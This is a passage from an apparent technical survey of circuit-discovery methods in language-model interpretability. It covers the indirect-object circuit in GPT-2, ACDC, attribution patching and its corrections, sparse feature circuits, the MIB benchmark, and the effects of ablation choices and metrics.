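| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
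| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to replace the name movers when these are missing |

Because each head matters only at certain positions, the circuit contains just 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

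### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues knocked out every head and position outside it, replacing each output with its average over ABC prompts from the same template. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference over the IOI prompts. C \ K is the circuit without a set of heads K, and M \ K is the full model without them.

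**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. They measured 0.46, which is 13% of the model's 3.56, and therefore say that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. This figure depends on the method of ablation.

Faithfulness cannot reveal missing duplicates, such as a second head that does the same job as one in the circuit. **Completeness** therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to further damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

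|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small. If the model contains two identical circuits and C is only one of them, removing all of C leaves nothing of it, while the model still works, so the gap is large.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets K, so the researchers tested only some of them. The gaps were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But when the researchers built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete. The sets with large gaps contain heads from several classes, which makes it hard to tell what is missing.

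**Minimality** requires every head to contribute something. For each head v in the circuit, there should be a set K of other heads such that

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. For example, once the other three S-inhibition heads are gone, removing 8.10 as well lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed with a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference, though for backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 it was only from 0.45 to 0.41. This test is much easier to pass than completeness, because one favourable K is enough and the researchers could choose a different one for each head.

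For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit of 13 heads by leaving out the negative and backup name movers and some of the induction and duplicate token heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to include the other 13 heads. The reason to include them is completeness, because the small circuit already had large gaps when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed. But the two circuits did about equally poorly under the deliberate search for bad cases.

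Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point to another weakness of this faithfulness measure. It averages before comparing, so errors on different prompts can cancel out. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 3.5 on each of two prompts, and a circuit gives 5.5 on one and 1.5 on the other. Both averages are 3.5, so the faithfulness gap is zero even though the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt. They propose comparing the outputs prompt by prompt and averaging the absolute differences, which gives 2 here. They call this the average unexplained effect. Dividing it by the average total effect and subtracting from 1 gives the proportion of the behaviour that a set of paths explains. This measure still can't detect missing duplicates, because if a model decided by majority vote among identical components, any majority of them would explain all of its behaviour.

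The diagram can also be tested by using it to predict a new failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the indirect object should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control where the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" here, which the diagram doesn't cover.

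### Decisions that the measurements left open

Wang and colleagues used path patching to measure effects at each step, but they had to decide what to measure. They chose a task whose rule they could already state, and designed the ABC prompts around the rule's central step, detecting repeated names. They also chose which inputs to trace. For the name movers, they traced only the queries, reasoning that the values simply copy names and that the keys at "Mary" probably contain little about the task because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence.

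The researchers sorted heads into roles by looking at attention patterns. They call two of the induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9, and the duplicate token head 0.10 "fuzzy" because these heads fit their classes only loosely. They found the backup name movers only because they suspected redundancy and knocked out the name movers together. As backups, they kept the eight heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers.

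The diagram's largest simplification is that it omits the MLP layers, which keep running in all three tests. Knocking out any one of them has little effect, except for the first, whose removal reverses the sign of the logit difference. But knocking out all the later ones together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The model therefore needs these layers for the task, and the 26 heads are a circuit only in the sense that they show how attention moves information between positions.

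Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show the role of human guesses even more openly in their study of induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They started with the simplest account, in which each input to the induction heads depends on a single source, and found that it explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's predictions. After inspecting attention patterns, they allowed more first-layer heads to pass on information about the token at their own position, which raised the figure to 48.6%. Including the last few tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. They then examined passages where the account still failed and noticed that one of the heads also promotes words simply because they appeared earlier. Adding the paths for this second function raised the figure to 73.5%.

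The search also takes a lot of computation. With 100 candidate senders and 200 pairs of prompts, passes C and D take 40,000 runs for one set of receivers, and they are repeated with each newly found group of heads as the next set. Even so, *APP* (2025) lists path patching among the most widely used techniques for finding circuits, and *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) still uses it to identify four groups of heads one after another. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published an algorithm that automatically chooses which connections to keep, but a person must still supply the task, the prompts and a threshold.

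## Automated search and gradient estimates

Exact patching takes one forward pass for each component or connection and each pair of prompts. This is often practical for attention heads. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) scored every head of Llama-3.1-8B in 97 minutes on its slowest task, and smaller models took seconds to minutes. But GPT-2 small, with only 144 heads, has about 32,000 connections if a head's queries, keys and values count as separate receivers. Testing each connection on 100 pairs of prompts would take about 3.2 million passes, and there are even more neurons and learned features to test.

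Since 2023, researchers have tried to automate the search through these connections, and to estimate the effects from gradients instead of measuring them.

### Pruning the graph with ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call their algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Once researchers have decided which parts of the model will be the nodes of the graph, it works as follows:

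1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and store every activation. Start with the full graph as the circuit.
2. Visit the nodes in reverse order, from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take the incoming connections one at a time. Remove the connection temporarily by sending the counterfactual activation along it. Connections that the algorithm deleted earlier also carry counterfactual activations.
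4. Compare the circuit's predictions with those of the full model. If removing the connection increases the difference by less than a threshold τ, delete it for good. Otherwise restore it.

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum over all tokens of p log(p/q), where p is the full model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.01 and the divergence so far is 0.050. If removing a connection raises the divergence to 0.056, the increase is less than τ, so ACDC deletes the connection and measures the next increase from 0.056. The threshold therefore limits the increase from each deletion but not the total. A thousand deletions that each raise the divergence by just under 0.01 could bring it to almost 10.

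Each deletion also changes the conditions for the next test. If two connections carry the same signal, ACDC can delete the first without affecting the output, but the second then becomes essential, so the circuit keeps whichever connection ACDC tests later. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting to choose, and it affected the result in one of their experiments.

The best-known test of ACDC uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. In the counterfactual prompts, the first year ends in 01, so almost any completion is valid. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and they covered all five types of component in the hand-made circuit.

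Conmy and colleagues took published circuits for five tasks as the correct answer and counted how many of their connections ACDC recovered, and how many others it included, at different thresholds. They scored the results by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. ACDC had a higher AUC than two adapted pruning methods on three of the five tasks. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly when they patched in counterfactual activations but recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold when they patched in zeros. Only these compiled models have an algorithm that is known for certain. Earlier researchers found the other reference circuits by patching and may have missed something, so a high AUC on those tasks shows only that a method agrees with their findings.

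ACDC also remains slow. It tests every connection, and the tests must run one after another because each depends on the previous deletions. According to *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), ACDC often takes hours to find one circuit.

### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed a much cheaper method, attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all patches at once. Let L(a) be the logit difference on the clean prompt when some activation has the value a and everything after it responds. Patching changes the value to a′, so the exact effect is L(a′) − L(a). If a′ is close to a, a straight line is a good approximation to L:

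L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇L(a).

The gradient ∇L(a) lists how fast the logit difference changes with each entry of the activation, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The estimated effect is therefore

(a′ − a) · ∇L(a),

the activation difference times the gradient. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds ∇L for every activation in the network in one backward pass. Attribution patching thus takes three passes per pair of prompts, however many components there are: a forward pass on each prompt to get the activations, and a backward pass from the clean run.

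Taking the gradient in the clean run estimates the effect of noising, which is the TIE with its sign reversed. To estimate the effect of denoising, the PIE, the gradient is taken in the counterfactual run. In the drug example, where Y = x + 2M + 3xM, the gradient with respect to M is 2 + 3x. This is 5 for a treated patient and 2 for an untreated one, which match the TIE and the PIE. The estimates are exact here because the outcome is linear in M once x is fixed. Attribution patching becomes inaccurate when the outcome curves as the patched activation moves from one value to the other.

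Attention often produces such curves, because the softmax levels off once one position has nearly all the weight. Suppose a later head gives the subject an attention weight of σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the logit difference is 4σ(s). The component we patch supplies the score s, which is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. The weight is then 0.993 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the counterfactual one, which gives logit differences of 3.97 and 2.00. Noising the component therefore lowers the logit difference by 1.97.

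At s = 5 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.027, so attribution patching estimates a change of −5 × 0.027 = −0.13 and the component looks unimportant. The exact change is −1.97, about fifteen times as large. At s = 0 the slope is 1, so the estimate for denoising is +5.00, about two and a half times the exact gain of 1.97.

### From components to connections

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the estimate to connections. A connection from head A to head B carries A's contribution to B's input. To estimate the effect of patching it, EAP multiplies the difference in A's output between the two prompts by the gradient with respect to B's input. All connections from A share the same difference, and all connections into B share the same gradient, so three passes are still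 enough. EAP averages these estimates over prompts, ranks the connections by absolute value, and keeps the top k.

EAP can't use KL divergence, ACDC's preferred metric. In an unpatched run, the KL divergence between the model and itself is 0, its minimum, so the gradient is zero and every connection would get a score of 0. Syed and colleagues instead used task metrics such as the logit difference.

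EAP had a higher AUC than ACDC on two of three tasks. ACDC runs one test per connection, so its computation grows with the number of connections, which is at most about the square of the number of nodes. This is still far more computation than EAP's three passes, but Syed and colleagues overstate the growth when they call it exponential in the number of nodes.

The estimates were inaccurate, though the AUC might suggest otherwise. On a task in which a small model completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were typically about twice too large. For the connections with the most extreme scores, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its clean to its counterfactual value and found that the metric levelled off along the way, as in the attention example. Rough estimates can still produce a high AUC, because they only need to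 separate important connections from the thousands that do almost nothing. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first, since it is faster, and then using ACDC to measure exact effects for the connections that EAP keeps. This combination gave better results than EAP alone.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

If one gradient is misleading because the slope changes, we can average the slope at several points along the path. Integrated gradients, an attribution method from 2017, does this. In the attention example, the slopes at s = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 average 0.395. Multiplying by the difference of 5 gives 1.97, which matches the exact effect. As we add points, the estimate converges to the exact effect, provided the curve is smooth and only the patched activation changes.

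Moving each activation separately would require separate runs for each one, which attribution patching was meant to avoid. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's EAP-IG (2024) moves all the activations together by mixing the embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions. It runs the model on each mixture and averages the gradients. It then multiplies the average by the activation difference, as in EAP. The number of passes depends on the number of mixtures, not the number of connections.

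This changes what the score estimates. In the drug example, treatment x and mediator M would now rise from 0 to 1 together. The gradient with respect to M, which is 2 + 3x, would average 3.5, halfway between the PIE of 2 and the TIE of 5. The gradient with respect to x along the direct route, which is 1 + 3M, would average 2.5. The two scores add up to the total effect of 6, with the interaction of 3 split equally between them. Even if the averaging is perfect, the EAP-IG score measures how much a component matters on average while the rest of the model changes from one prompt to the other, which is neither a noising nor a denoising effect.

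Another version, which the benchmark *MIB* calls EAP-IG-activations, interpolates between the stored activations instead of the embeddings. It is closer to the patching experiment, but it has to handle parts of the network that feed into each other in separate runs, so it takes more compute in deep models.

### Corrections and their measured errors

AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) keeps the single gradient but corrects two cases where it misses important components. The first is patches that change a head's queries or keys. For these, AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows, which would give the correct −1.97 in the attention example. The second is effects that cancel. Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 0.4 through a later layer, but the gradient estimates that reduction as 1.0. The total estimate is then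 0, although the true effect is 0.6. AtP* repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so the component still gets a substantial score.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such repairs are incomplete because most of the error comes from the network's later response to the patch. Writing δ for the activation difference a′ − a, they extend the approximation by one term:

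exact effect = δ · ∇L + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The matrix H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the metric, so the added term measures how the slope changes in the direction of the patch. H is far too large to compute in full, but the term requires only the product Hδ, which backpropagation can compute with a second backward pass. For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang compared this curvature with that of the neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature made them much worse.

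When the remainder is large, one correction isn't enough. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into K equal steps and apply the correction at each step. In the attention example, the methods give:

| Method | Noising, from s = 5 to 0 | Denoising, from s = 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | −1.97 | +1.97 |
| Attribution patching | −0.13 | +5.00 |
| With one second-order correction | −0.46 | +5.00 |
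| With five correction steps | −1.95 | +2.00 |

The single correction does not change the denoising estimate because the curvature happens to be zero at s = 0. This also affects the reliability score proposed as a warning sign, which divides the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. The score is about 2.5 for noising, which correctly indicates a poor estimate, but 0 for denoising, even though that estimate is off by 3.03.

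In a test on Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, but only 36% of those flagged had errors that large, so it saves some work but leaves a lot to check.

To compare corrections, Zhang and Wang took the five components with the largest exact effects on each prompt. They averaged the absolute errors of the estimates and divided by the range of the exact effects. Some of their results, in percent:

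| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

A single correction lowered the error by 4% to 92% in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. In the other, Pythia-410M on indirect objects, it overshot and doubled the error. Most of the reductions are smaller than the 72–90% that Zhang and Wang report for attention heads in their summary.

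Factual recall stands out because at least half of the error remains in every model, whatever the method. This is also true of integrated gradients applied to one head at a time, which has an error of 41% for Gemma-2-2B, against 52% for attribution patching. This is odd, because averaging slopes along the patch should converge to the exact effect. Either the metric changes so abruptly that sampling ten points misses the change, or the gradient methods and the exact patches don't measure quite the same intervention. Until someone settles this, it would be unwise to rely on gradient estimates for factual recall without checking the top components by exact patching.

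The corrections matter most for components near the cut-off. In the indirect object task, uncorrected attribution patching placed 19 of the 20 GPT-2 heads with the largest exact effects in its top 20. It missed head 4.11, one of the previous token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. That head ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

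Exact measurements can also correct the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components and adds their median error to the estimates for all unmeasured components. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. For the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

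Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over a larger dataset doesn't remove them. When Zhang and colleagues measured each attention head's typical error on calibration prompts and added it to the average estimate on new ones, the error on factual completion fell by 75–79%. Using the average exact effects from the calibration prompts instead was 6 to 15 times less accurate. A head's effect varies a lot between prompts, and the error of its estimate varies less.

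### Sparse feature circuits

Gradient estimates make it practical to search for circuits of learned features, of which a model can have hundreds of thousands. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use sparse autoencoders to extract them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each feature is a fixed direction v, and its coefficient f measures how strongly it is active. Training keeps most of the f's at zero for any given text. The vector b is constant, and ε is the reconstruction error. Since the sum equals x exactly, researchers can treat the features and ε as nodes in the model's computation graph without changing its output.

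The method then follows the same steps as for heads. Marks and colleagues ran both prompts, computed the gradient with respect to every f and ε, estimated each node's effect, and discarded the nodes whose average effect was below a threshold. They did the same for the connections between the remaining nodes. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated the effects of those in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients with ten points.

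They tested the method on verb agreement. In Pythia-70M, a circuit of about 100 nodes reproduced most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to reproduce half. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 and 50,000. Part of this advantage comes from the error nodes, because each one is a whole vector that can carry anything the features missed. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely reduced performance. The evaluation also leaves the first third of the network intact, since early features respond to specific words that differ between the training and test sentences.

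Crowdworkers who rated the features and neurons of Pythia-70M found the features easier to interpret. In sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees has", Marks and colleagues found features that detect the subject's number and then promote matching verbs. Other features detect the end of the relative clause and carry the number to that position. To keep the circuits small enough to label by hand, the researchers chose thresholds that left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. These circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they account for about a fifth of the model's preference for the correct verb.

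### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach to the approximation error by replacing the MLP layers with a model that is easier to analyse. Barez and colleagues discuss this strategy as circuit discovery with replacement models. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream in one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also fixed the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values, and added correction terms so that the replacement gives the same output as the original model.

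With these parts fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of the activities of earlier features, plus the contributions of the prompt's tokens and the correction terms. An earlier feature's exact contribution to a later one is therefore its activity times the weight of the connection between them, with no linear approximation needed. An attribution graph shows these contributions, with the minor ones pruned.

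The contributions are exact rather than estimated for the replacement model on that prompt, but the original MLP layers may compute the same result in another way. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also can't show why a head attended to one word and not another, which was the central question about the name movers in the indirect object task. Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features in the original model and observing whether the output changes as predicted, so patching is again the final test.

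### Comparing methods on MIB

A method can estimate the effects of single components accurately and still find a poor circuit, or find a good circuit despite estimating those effects poorly. For example, Zhang and Wang found that GIM, which adjusts the gradients passing through the softmax and was designed to find faithful circuits, estimated single effects worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The circuit track of *MIB* therefore tests the circuits a method finds instead of its effect estimates. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks that include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

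A method submits a score for every node or connection. The benchmark then builds circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, gives everything outside the circuit its counterfactual activation, and computes

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the average logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model, and ∅ the empty circuit, in which everything is counterfactual. Two scores summarise the resulting curve of faithfulness against circuit size:

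- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it rewards circuits that make the model do well at the task.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 means that circuits of every size behave like the full model.

In the original comparison, EAP-IG with interpolated embeddings did best on average. A shared task in 2025 invited others to improve on it, and Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, tested the entries on prompts that participants hadn't seen. These are some of the results for indirect objects:

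| Method | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of connections | 2.30 | 1.21 | – | – |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, embeddings | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Improved selection of connections | 1.89 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Scoring of whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

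The ensemble averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a method that learns which connections to keep. The entry with improved selection starts from EAP-IG scores and drops connections whose scores don't have a consistent sign across samples of prompts. It then optimises the choice among the remaining connections jointly. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the metric.

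A high CPR and a low CMD require different circuits. A CPR of 2.43 means that faithfulness averages 2.43 over all circuit sizes, so the curve is on average at least 1.43 away from 1, and the same circuits cannot also have a CMD of 0.03. To get a high CPR, one keeps the connections with the largest positive scores and leaves out those that push towards the wrong answer, such as the ones from the negative name movers, whereas a low CMD requires including these harmful connections too, by ranking on absolute value.

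On Qwen-2.5, EAP-IG also has a higher CPR than exact patching, both here and on multiple-choice questions (1.16 against 0.85), even though it is an approximation of exact patching. One possible reason is that exact patching measures each connection while the rest of the model is intact, whereas a circuit has to work while most of the model carries counterfactual activations. EAP-IG averages over states between the two prompts, which may be closer to the circuit's conditions. This can't be the full explanation, because exact patching still scores higher on GPT-2.

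Changing how the gradient passes through the network can also help. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradients in EAP and EAP-IG with coefficients from relevance patching, and finds that this substitution works well both for connections between whole components of Llama 3.1 and for finer units.

By September 2026 the leading method was Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr). *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes it as learning the ranking directly. Each component has an adjustable score. At every training step the method draws a random circuit size k and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. It then mixes each component's ordinary activation with its counterfactual one according to its weight, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. Because k varies, one training run produces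 a ranking for all sizes. After a single step of simple gradient descent the scores would, on average, equal a centred form of the integrated gradients that EAP-IG uses. Further steps let MAttr learn how components work in combination.

MAttr's average CPR on the leaderboard was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a value of 1.6 at some circuit sizes can make up for 0.4 at others. CPR also depends mostly on large circuits. Even a random ranking gains about 0.25 from circuits with at least half of the components, because faithfulness must reach 1 when the circuit is the whole model. They add a measure of how often the circuit favors the correct answer, which gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, MAttr scores higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the type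 of component.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined MAttr's published circuits on the benchmark's public test prompts. Faithfulness rises quickly with circuit size, so the small circuits are good, but most of MAttr's lead in CPR comes from circuits that exceed the full model's logit difference. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and task, MAttr's CMD is about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for their own method, JuntaLearner, which scores components in sets.

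## How replacement values, metrics and units change the measured effect

Every measured effect depends on what researchers replace an activation with, how they measure the change in the output, and how large a part of the network they overwrite at once. *MIB* tests every circuit with counterfactual activations and the logit difference. The same circuit, or a single head, can get a very different score under a different test.

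### What to put in an activation's place

Ablation removes a component's information by overwriting its activation with a replacement value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can harm the model. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers need. Spoofing inserts wrong information, so that later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Ideally, a measure of how much the model relies on a component would include only the effect of deletion.

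Suppose a head outputs a single number h, which is 5 for singular subjects and 3 for plural ones. The two kinds of prompt are equally common, and later layers turn h into a logit difference of 2(h − 4) in favour of the singular verb. For a singular subject, the logit difference is normally +2. Ablating the head changes it as follows:

| Ablation | Replacement value | Logit difference | Question it answers |
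|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −8 | What if the head adds nothing to the residual stream? |
| Mean | 4, the average over the task's prompts | 0 | What if the head supplies only what these prompts share on average? |
| Resample | 5 or 3, from a random prompt | +2 or −2 | What if the head's output comes from an unrelated prompt in the same task? |
| Counterfactual | 3, from the matching plural prompt | −2 | How much does the difference between these two prompts matter here? |
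| Gaussian noise | Whatever the head outputs after noise on some embeddings | Varies | What if certain words are unreadable? |
| Optimal | 4, the constant with the lowest average loss | 0 | How well could the model do without the head's information? |

Zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 10 and mean ablation lowers it by 2, although neither replacement contains any information about the subject. The extra drop of 8 is due to spoofing, because the later layers process a value of 0 as an extreme case of a plural subject rather than as a neutral value.

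Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's own proposal. It uses the constant a* that minimises

E[loss(model with the component set to a, full model)],

where E is the average over the task's prompts and the loss is the KL divergence between the two outputs. They start from the mean and search by gradient descent. On average, no zero, mean or resample ablation of the same component can give a lower loss. Each of these methods inserts either a constant or a random value unrelated to the prompt, and an average over many constants cannot be better than the best one.

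In the small example the mean is optimal, but in GPT-2 small it usually isn't. On the indirect object task, optimal ablation of the median component causes 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra loss from the other methods to spoofing. Of these four methods, optimal ablation also gives the ranking of components closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for the mean and resampling. Counterfactual ablation needs a matching prompt for every prompt, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one.

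The choice of ablation method also affects which circuits look good. On the same task, circuits with 1,000 connections had 32% lower loss with optimal ablation than with counterfactual ablation, and 88% lower loss than with resampling. Under optimal ablation, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand is close to the best for its size, since the best circuit found has only 29% lower loss. Under the other methods, automated searches found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% lower loss than the one found by hand.

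These results don't prove that optimal ablation gives the right answer for circuits. A constant can still carry information that all the prompts share, such as that the next word should be a name. Li and Janson also fit one vector per component while they search for the circuit, so some of the low loss may come from the fitted vectors rather than the circuit. *MIB* includes a version that fits the vectors beforehand, one component at a time, by minimising the model's ordinary prediction loss.

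### Noise or a different word

Meng and colleagues traced facts by adding noise to the subject's embeddings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with substituting a similar subject of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with substitution. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was always two to five times as high with noise as with substitution.

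On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, substitution gave more concentrated effects than noise. Effects in GPT-2 XL were also more concentrated when Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant instead of adding noise. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and 20.2% with noise, while windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

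On the indirect object task, Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the mechanism they wanted to study. They changed only the second "John" in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Substituting "Mary" there gives another normal sentence with the roles reversed, and the name movers attend to the other name. On clean prompts, these heads direct 58% of their attention to the correct name, but after noise they split it between the two names (26% and 21%). Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after substitution (a normalised score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). With noise, head 0.10 seemed to harm performance, although on clean prompts it helps by detecting the repeated name.

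The result also depends on which words are changed. Patching missed most of the name movers when the second "John" was changed. When Zhang and Nanda instead changed the first "John" and "Mary", almost every variant of the method found all three. These edits test different steps, because changing the second "John" alters which name is repeated, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" alters the names that the heads copy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the distance between the prompts also affects whether noising and denoising agree on which heads matter.

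### When probability and logit difference disagree

Suppose the correct answer is "Mary", and a counterfactual run gives "Mary" a logit of 2 and "John" a logit of 4. All other tokens together weigh as much as a single token with a logit of 5. The table shows two possible patches (the numbers are invented):

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
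| Counterfactual | 2 | 4 | −2 | 3.5% |
| Patch that adds 2 to both names | 4 | 6 | −2 | 9.0% |
| Patch that adds 2 to "Mary" and 3 to "John" | 4 | 7 | −3 | 4.2% |

A head that promotes names in general leaves the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged but more than doubles the probability of "Mary". If the patch promotes "John" even more than "Mary", the probability of "Mary" can rise while the logit difference falls. Like Heimersheim and Nanda, Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference. But a researcher who uses it to study why the model produces a name at all would miss the heads that promote names in general.

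Probability also can't fall below zero, so measuring effects by probability can miss harmful components such as the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. In their runs with a substituted name, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to count as harmful. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, so they didn't detect it using probability, but they detected both heads using the logit difference. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability.

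In factual recall, the evidence that the model looks up the fact at the subject's last token depends on the metric. With noise, the summed effects of the MLP layers at that token were 1.74 times those at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference, which favours the middle tokens. With substitution, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22, so both metrics favoured the last token. Zhang and Nanda recommend substitution and the logit difference, based on denoising experiments in models with up to six billion parameters.

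### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

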